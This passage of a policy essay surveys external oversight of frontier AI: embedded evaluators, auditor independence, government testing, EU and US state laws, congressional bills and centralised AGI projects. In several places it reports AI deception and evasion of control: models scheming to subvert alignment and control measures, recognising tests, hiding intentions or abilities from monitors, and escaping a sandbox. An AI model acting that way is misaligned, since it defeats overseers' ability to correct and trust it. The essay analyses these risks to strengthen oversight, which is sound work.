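2. The company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
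4. The company can't retaliate against unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and evaluators have funding that will survive them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, but not access to customers' sensitive data.

The right to publish matters most for public oversight, because without it an evaluator would only help the company learn about itself. The funding condition will probably be the hardest to meet, and the letter doesn't say who should provide the money.

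The letter cites AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Under AEF-1, evaluators also choose their own methods, including what to measure and what counts as a failure.

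According to the AI Evaluator Forum, the early adopters include the evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio, the last of which works on biological risks. Their adoption shows that evaluators are willing to work to the standard, but it binds a company only after the company signs a contract that includes the terms. Even then, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator whose fee is guaranteed may worry that it will lose the next job if its report is harsh.

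### Seven choices about embedded evaluation

When a company agrees to admit evaluators, most of the practical questions are still open. Charnock and colleagues divide these into seven and recommend an answer to each. They focus on the risks of companies using AI for their own research and operations.

1. *What can evaluators examine?* At a minimum, they should examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend.
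2. *How do they gather information?* They can use the company's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend all three, so that evaluators can check one against another. A company that refuses a request should explain why.
3. *How long do they stay?* The visit could have a fixed length, a flexible one or no end. They recommend continuous assessment, because the technology changes so quickly.
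4. *When do they come?* The company could invite them when it likes, or they could come at regular intervals, after particular events or unannounced. Continuous assessment makes this less important, but a serious incident or major change should still trigger its own investigation.
5. *What are the terms?* The two sides should agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before the work begins.
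6. *What do they publish?* The options run from nothing at all to a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues want a detailed report at least every three months, in which evaluators say whether any redaction affects their conclusions.
7. *Whom do they warn about a serious problem?* A named senior employee should be responsible for dealing with the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government if the company still fails to act.

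The company should then publish its own report on which recommendations it will adopt and how. Most published test results don't include a developer's account of what it will do about someone else's criticism.

For now, though, an evaluator's warnings would mostly go to people inside the company. Charnock and colleagues also mention contracts that let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, as a way to manage legal and reputational risk, but this is not one of their main recommendations. Such a clause would defeat the purpose of the evaluation, because a company would have most reason to withdraw when the findings were worst. At the least, evaluators would need the right to announce that the company had withdrawn.

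Companies also have reason to worry about trade secrets, because an evaluator in the office may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, separate workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that working on site can be safer than deep remote access, because a hacker might steal a remote evaluator's password. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who also want evaluators to see more than a model's outputs, examine technical safeguards for remote work. Remote access could matter for smaller groups that can't move staff into a company's headquarters for months.

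Evaluators' notes could also end up in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. Charnock and colleagues fear that this risk could discourage companies from taking part while auditing is voluntary. But such a report might be the best evidence available to someone harmed by an AI system.

An investigation at OpenAI shows that auditors working inside a company may still be unable to answer some questions for themselves if their access is limited. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. They could not query the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant infrastructure. There was also so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

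### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo Research, one of the outside testers that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, sets out a more specific plan in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It objects that outsiders have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage is too late to catch dangers from internal use and reveals little about the company's own controls, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

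Training records can help with that last problem. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which OpenAI's o3 went from mentioning that it might be in a test 2 per cent of the time to over 20 per cent during one stage of training. They warn that a model can also stop expressing a bad intention without losing it. Testing only the finished model would miss this, but an auditor with access to earlier versions might see the model start expressing the intention and later stop.

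Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows this to "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

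1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

Evaluators need different evidence for each claim. Charnock and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of training tasks to see whether a model could earn rewards by cheating. Evaluators could also read records of what models did during internal use and test how reliably the company's monitors catch deception in a model's reasoning.

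The claims also depend on one another. Auditors cannot prove from a sample of records that a model never attempted subversion, though a single record could disprove it. Clean records are even weaker evidence if the model can hide its reasoning, so the claim about internal use is only as strong as the claim about detection. An overall verdict of "low risk" would hide this weakness, but a report on each claim would show which ones failed and which ones nobody could test.

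But evaluators who work this way can easily overlook dangers that the claims don't mention. A model that doesn't tend to subvert its developers could still tell a parent the wrong dose of medicine. Apollo Research calls its principles a minimal starting point, and the public would also need evaluators who work from different principles.

Apollo Research is trying the method at OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 16 November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months there examining the four claims.

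### The industry's narrower view

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, gives outside assessors a smaller part. In its approach, a developer's own staff assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outsiders can support them at either stage. The first function it lists for outsiders is confirmation, which means checking how the developer did its assessments and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Outsiders may also apply their own methods.

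The main difference is who decides what access assessors get. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would give evaluators a standing right to the same information as senior staff. The Frontier Model Forum's approach also focuses on particular models and their safeguards, while Brundage and colleagues want to examine the whole company.

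The Frontier Model Forum has a reasonable efficiency argument for using outside assessors selectively. Qualified assessors are scarce, and the Forum thinks they are most valuable when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability or a developer is trying a new safeguard. It also points out that internal teams know their systems deeply, and says that outside assessments can't replace their work. Having outsiders confirm a developer's results is useful too, and is part of an AAL-2 audit, but it is better for catching careless calculations than for showing that the developer asked the wrong question. And if developers decide when to bring in outside assessors, they can choose not to be assessed.

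The Forum published this view in August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI, both members, promised considerably more a year later.

### Auditors the public did not choose

Outsiders can rerun an open test but not an audit that depends on secret evidence, so the public has to trust the auditor, whom the company has usually chosen.

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible but argues that their terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He thinks the role of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, looks a lot like contract work because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned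 down. A reader unfamiliar with these organisations would struggle to judge how independent they are.

Auditors' reliance on client fees makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Rules for accountants typically treat an auditor's independence as threatened once one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that level because there are few frontier developers to audit.

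The field is also small. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper helped write both *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and both signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* also has authors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which would probably gain work if companies adopted its recommendations. The proposals may still be right, but these ties make their agreement weaker evidence for them.

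Supporters reply that the public doesn't have to trust auditors blindly. If evaluators publish the terms they worked under, readers can see what the evaluators couldn't examine and discount the findings accordingly. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency", and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work. Published terms help readers judge how much an honest evaluator could have found, but they are less useful for judging whether the evaluator is honest.

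Using several evaluators at once discourages leniency more directly, because the others may contradict a lenient one. This works best when they study the same thing. OpenAI's four evaluators each have their own focus, so they may check one another less than four evaluators with a shared focus would.

Published disagreements are probably the strongest of these replies. Members of the public can't inspect a training log, but they can see that two experts who inspected it reached different conclusions, and can ask the company why. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to encourage evaluators to report such disagreements, including those with the company's own staff. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct mistakes in a draft, and would put its objections on record with the auditor's answers. However, evaluators who come from the same circles and were selected by the same company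 may agree too readily.

The public could also have some say over who qualifies as an auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants who audit public companies. This nonprofit could withdraw bad auditors' accreditation. A government would approve its standards, which would give voters some influence, though a very indirect one. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they check.

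Open testing can also provide a check on auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluation as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers. If an auditor approves a chatbot and volunteers then find an obvious fault in it, they have a reason to doubt the auditor as well as the company. If a company never releases a system, the public would have to rely on a second auditor or an employee willing to speak out.

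## Government testing and audits required by law

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their auditors, and either company could decide not to invite them back. People who want governments to test models, or to require audits by law, think companies shouldn't have that choice. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen made this argument in a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but objected that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in place.

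Supporters of legally required audits first raise the problem of access. A company with something to hide has the least reason to invite an auditor, so voluntary schemes work poorly for the companies that most need auditing, whereas a legal duty applies to every company.

A common standard that binds every company would also remove much of the disadvantage of testing carefully. If one company tests a model for two months and its rival tests for a week, the rival launches first. In the earlier example of medicine doses, a regulator could set the limit for dangerous answers at 1 per cent, specify which versions of the product to test, and require every company to report the results for each version.

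When a model fails a test, an advocacy group can publish the result and hope that customers respond, but a regulator can fine the company or keep the model off the market.

The common standard is the weakest part of this argument, because a regulator needs to know what to measure, and a law could force every company to pass the same bad test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still very hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most.

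Even a well-designed testing law may give the public little direct oversight. A government with full access to a model might publish a detailed report, announce only that it has examined the model, or disclose nothing. Some laws let outsiders file complaints or report incidents, while others only give them access to published information.

### What the government institutes test and publish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over about two years, and its tests cover hacking, chemistry, biology and other subjects.

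The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also relies on voluntary agreements. It concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and compares American models with foreign ones. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

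In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor also released joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But no law requires either institute to publish its findings, so officials decide which results the public sees, within any limits they have agreed with the developer.

The American government has since asked for more time with new models. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an executive order, signed in June 2026, that calls on developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. Thirty days is a great improvement on the week or less that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the review doesn't help the public much if the government doesn't share the results. In September, the White House was still withholding even its testing framework, CBS News reported.

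### A public finding: two OpenAI models and Zero Energy

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, a report published by Britain's AISI on 1 December 2026, shows how much a government tester can tell the public. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak point for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted weak point and much better security.

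AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra then broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

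AISI had reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and poorly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the same institute ran both this test and the later one and named the models, readers can see how quickly the danger grew, although the two networks are too different to compare scores directly.

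The report also acknowledges its limits. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do, and perhaps what someone who stole them could do with them, but not what an ordinary customer could. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The public could not influence the release. Constantin writes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before its release, and that OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the report came out. AISI could not have blocked the launch in any case. The report did lead the National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their defences at once.

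The finding was also fairly easy to publish, because OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability and AISI agreed. The report is therefore little evidence of whether AISI would publish a result that a developer disputed, especially if the developer could respond by withholding its next model. Readers also cannot yet use Zero Energy to compare companies, although AISI expects to test other developers' models.

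### European law

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

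Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents and can test a model, either directly or through independent experts it appoints. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

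The Act doesn't specify exactly how to carry out an evaluation. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is more specific. It requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A company is also exempt if it searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

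The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies a reason to judge few people qualified. An official list of approved evaluators would make it harder for them to claim a shortage.

After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to sue these evaluators or close their accounts for testing or publishing in good faith, as long as the evaluators follow the rules for disclosing flaws. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, though companies still decide who qualifies for access.

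The public sees less than the AI Office does. Signatories send the Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The public also has weaker rights to complain than businesses that build products on a model. Article 89 lets these businesses complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. A patients' association can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, but it has no equivalent right to an investigation of the underlying model.

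### Three American state laws

American states have mostly started with disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among states and foreign governments on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the laws of California, New York and Illinois all do this and also address incident reporting. The three laws differ in who checks the companies.

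California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none need only say so. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but they must give their reasons.

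Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Unusually, members of the public can also report incidents to the office. They can't use public-records law to read other people's reports, but the office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish annual reports. That office could become more useful to the public than the 72-hour reporting deadline because it can compare companies.

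Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

| Law | Outside check | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | External evaluators, with exceptions; tests by the Commission | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
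| California SB 53 | None required | Frameworks; summaries of risk assessments; anonymised incident summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Assessment by a state office | Frameworks; the office's annual reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Frameworks |

An annual audit fills the most obvious gap in California's law, which doesn't require anyone outside a company to check that it follows its own framework. But if an auditor judges the company only by that framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy, and the median framework scored just 18 per cent in Stelling and colleagues' study. The audit's findings also have to reach people who can use them. Legal duties to audit can achieve very little, as New York City's law on hiring software has shown.

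The state laws also leave out many harms that people would want prevented. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, says the laws define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. A chatbot that told 200 parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine on 200 different days would fall outside that definition, however many children were hurt. Legislators have a reason to put the worst dangers first, but this would leave most of what the patients' association cares about to open testing or ordinary consumer law.

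### The White House accord

At the federal level, the main commitments are promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the name that Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

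1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

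The design is sensible for a company that wants to manage itself well. It resembles the way banks separate the people who take risks from those who check those risks, and managers find it harder to ignore an auditor who can go straight to the board. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own directors, and the accord gives the public no right to read it and no one to complain to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

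The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

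The deadlines let outsiders check some commitments that were previously too vague to check. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal will suggest that the company has not hired one. But a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December with an auditor who never finishes, since there is no deadline for completing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline. The dates are also in an odd order, because the auditor may arrive a month before the company has written the standards it is supposed to be judged by.

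### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have been trying to replace voluntary commitments with legal requirements since June 2026, and their proposals have become stronger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have established CAISI in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary.

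Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned its central part into the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this speed as impressive. This version included annual independent audits and a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. As Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains, it would still have taken precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures. This mattered greatly for public oversight because the states have so far done the most to make American developers publish information.

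*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. It could therefore require a company to undergo an evaluation without requiring any particular result.

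Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden on the developer, whereas under most laws the regulator has to show that a product is dangerous. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. That would cover models like the ones that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July, which no member of the public could have tested. Models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which might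 allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This may be its most important provision for the public, because someone harmed by a model could sue the developer even if officials chose not to publish a finding or enforce a standard. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over documents.

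The weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In AISI's tests, models took only eight months to go from a first success against a poorly defended network to complete success against a hardened one.

A shortage of staff could also weaken any of these bills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar blueprint, points out that a federal pre-release check binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If CAISI falls behind, it has to either delay models that may be safe or approve models it has hardly examined, and companies and politicians would press hard for approval.

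### Private verifiers and a European taskforce

FRONTIER and MONITOR would address the shortage of government testers by using independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government authorises to check developers or their models. The government chooses the outcomes it wants, the verifiers work out how to test for them, and a developer that passes gets a certificate. A verifier that certifies unsafe models can lose its authorisation.

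Andrew Freedman argues that technology changes too fast for detailed rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he calls instead for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results, an idea promoted by Fathom, the organisation he runs. Competition could well produce better tests. If one verifier finds a way to catch models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, others will have to match it, even if the regulations stay the same.

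Competition could also produce easier tests. If developers choose their verifier and pay the fee, a lenient one will attract business, as happened with the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The threat of losing a licence discourages this only if failures come to light quickly and people can trace them to a bad certificate. A rare catastrophe would come too late to deter lenient testing. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a levy on the industry.

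The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether a market of private verifiers is necessary. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. This seems right for the few most dangerous models, but private verifiers make more sense if the law eventually covers dozens of companies and thousands of products.

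A certificate is also much less informative to readers than a report. It shows that a model passed, but not the margin, the version tested, or what the verifier couldn't examine. Unless the law required verifiers to publish those details, the public would have to trust another private body.

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) deal with the quality of the tests themselves in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. ("GPAI" is short for general-purpose AI.) They observe that the AI Act made evaluations compulsory when no standards existed to ensure that they were any good, and propose a taskforce of evaluation experts within the EU's new AI institutions. It would set standards with four aims:

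- *Internal validity*: the test measures what it is supposed to measure, and the score isn't an accident of how someone worded the questions.
- *External validity*: the result holds outside the test.
- *Reproducibility*: the same test gives the same result when someone repeats it.
- *Portability*: other organisations can run the test, on other models.

The last two matter most for outside oversight. If a consumer group could run an official test on a released model, it could check the regulator's work as well as the company's. But developers can train a model on any questions that become public. A taskforce could address this by publishing the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret and replacing them regularly.

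### Capture, political control and secrecy

Critics of government oversight worry that the companies will end up controlling it. Regulators need experts, most of whom work for the developers or hope to, and companies can afford to draft laws and lobby for them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. If the company best known for supporting regulation promotes such a bill, other companies may push for even weaker rules.

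The draft shows that companies try to shape the law, but not that they succeed, since legislators had three stronger proposals less than two months later. Voluntary arrangements offer little protection from capture because the companies already write the rules. It is better to make companies' influence visible, for example by publishing their comments on draft standards and giving civil society the money and access to respond. Strict rules could still be weakened in the years after a law passes, when public attention moves on and the companies' lobbyists remain.

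Political control is a more serious problem, because the powers that make government oversight attractive also increase this risk. According to PBS News, CAISI's officials have already been asked to report informally to the White House. A government may be keener to publicise the faults of a Chinese model than those of an American one, even if it runs every test honestly. A president who could withhold a licence could also use that power to punish a company for its politics. This worry isn't far-fetched, given that Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". The conflict of interest would be worse still if the government owned the model it was testing.

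Legislators could limit these dangers by giving the head of the testing body a fixed term, requiring written reasons for every refusal, and letting companies appeal to a court. Those measures protect companies from unfair treatment, but the public also needs protection from favouritism, which neither the testing body nor the favoured company has a reason to challenge. A second tester helps because if AISI or the EU's AI Office examines a model that CAISI has approved and publishes a worse result, American officials will have to explain their decision. State laws provide a similar check within the United States, which is a good reason for Congress not to override them.

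Governments also keep secrets, and officials can use security to hide their own mistakes, much as companies can use trade secrets.

The Zero Energy report is the best reply to this objection. AISI reported which models it tested, how many runs succeeded, what they cost and what went wrong with the setup, without giving criminals a usable plan of attack. AISI published this voluntarily. A law could require such publication by setting a deadline for the main results, allowing officials to withhold only specified kinds of detail, and letting an independent body see what they withheld.

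## Accountability inside a single central project

Regulators and auditors have to watch several companies at once, each with its own secrets and reasons to hurry. Supporters of centralised development would instead combine frontier work in one project and write oversight into its founding rules. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

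### The case for one project

A single project would be easier to oversee than several. Skilled evaluators are scarce. If there were only one developer, they could all run the same tests on the same models, and anyone who knew that project thoroughly would know the whole frontier.

A single central project would also have less reason to cut corners. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A project without rivals could set one list of danger thresholds and keep to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) writes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a developer with a long lead can pause when its models reach a critical level and let its safety staff test more safeguards, whereas one with competitors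 close behind may lose the race by waiting.

Companies also hide test results partly because competitors would learn from them, and a project with no competitors would lose that excuse.

Finally, a board with authority over the project could stop the work directly, or refuse to let training begin. A regulator that wants to stop a company may have to defend its order in court, often after the company has trained the model.

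Most of this case depends on the project being the only one. An American project that absorbed every American company would still be racing China. Bostrom accepts that no form of central project, including the one he proposes, would by itself prevent rivals from appearing. Each would also need a ban on other projects or a lead so large that nobody tried to catch up.

### A national project under government command

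In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project less dangerous if the government sets one up, but takes no position on whether doing so is wise. The answer has seven parts and draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

*Reporting duties.* Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The rules would specify the tests for detecting each ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, the American government's network for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than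 one.

Employees who thought the project was taking too much risk could use a dissent channel, anonymously if a stand-in spoke for them. A panel, ideally from outside their chain of command, would have to try to resolve the dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risks of AI.

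*Red lines and pauses.* If a model gained certain abilities, such as being able to guide an amateur through making and using a biological weapon, development would stop until the staff had dealt with the danger. Reporting would start well below these thresholds to give the leaders some warning. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt.

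Before each major step, such as starting to train a model or letting staff use it, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step is safe. A supermajority of the project's board would have to agree. This would put the burden of proof on the builders, so the project would stop if nobody knew whether the model was safe.

Hastings-Woodhouse bases the board on the one that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The nuclear board has up to five experts, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can only make recommendations, but an act of Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. The AGI board's members would be civilians who specialise in catastrophic AI risks. They would judge whether a model was technically safe and leave decisions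 about its strategic use to others.

A special inspector general could check whether the project followed its safety rules and whether those rules worked. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe before each step, so that the estimate didn't come from the people who wanted to go ahead.

*Intelligence and crisis planning.* Another office would track China's progress and plan for emergencies, including an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. It would be separate from the builders, who would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

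A national laboratory would develop ways to verify that countries were complying with an AI treaty, such as chips that block forbidden computations. Its staff would need less strict security clearances, and it could work with other countries.

The board would approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have and how far they could speed up the project's own research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

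Test results would go to the board, certain officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk monitors. The public would see much less. If the project came under the Defense Department, that department's inspector general would report on it to Congress twice a year, and the reports would become public within 60 days, without any material that might endanger national security. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's crisis plan, if the project paused because of an imminent catastrophe, the United States would tell China and ideally provide evidence of the dangerous abilities, but the plan includes no similar step for telling the American public.

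The board is a strong check on engineers but a weaker one on a president, who would choose its members and might have committed heavily to the project's success. A friendly Senate could confirm five experts who all favoured going ahead, whatever their parties. The board would also depend on tests that may not work, since a model can hide its abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. This conclusion follows from the rules, but a board might struggle to keep refusing a government that believed it was in an arms race.

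### An international laboratory

Other proposals would give control to several governments. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. The name is a poor guide to how a project would be overseen, because people use it for very different plans and because CERN, as Chatham House notes, has focused on basic science rather than technical standards or benchmarks.

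The most drastic proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). One secure facility would do all the world's advanced AI research, and a global limit on the computing power used in a training run would make such work illegal anywhere else. If countries agreed to this plan and obeyed it, it would do more than the other proposals to end the race. *Taking control* (2023) backs the same plan and promises the world "democratic oversight" of the facility, which would have closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances. Governments might manage that oversight through their delegates, but their citizens would have to trust the delegates' account of what went on inside.

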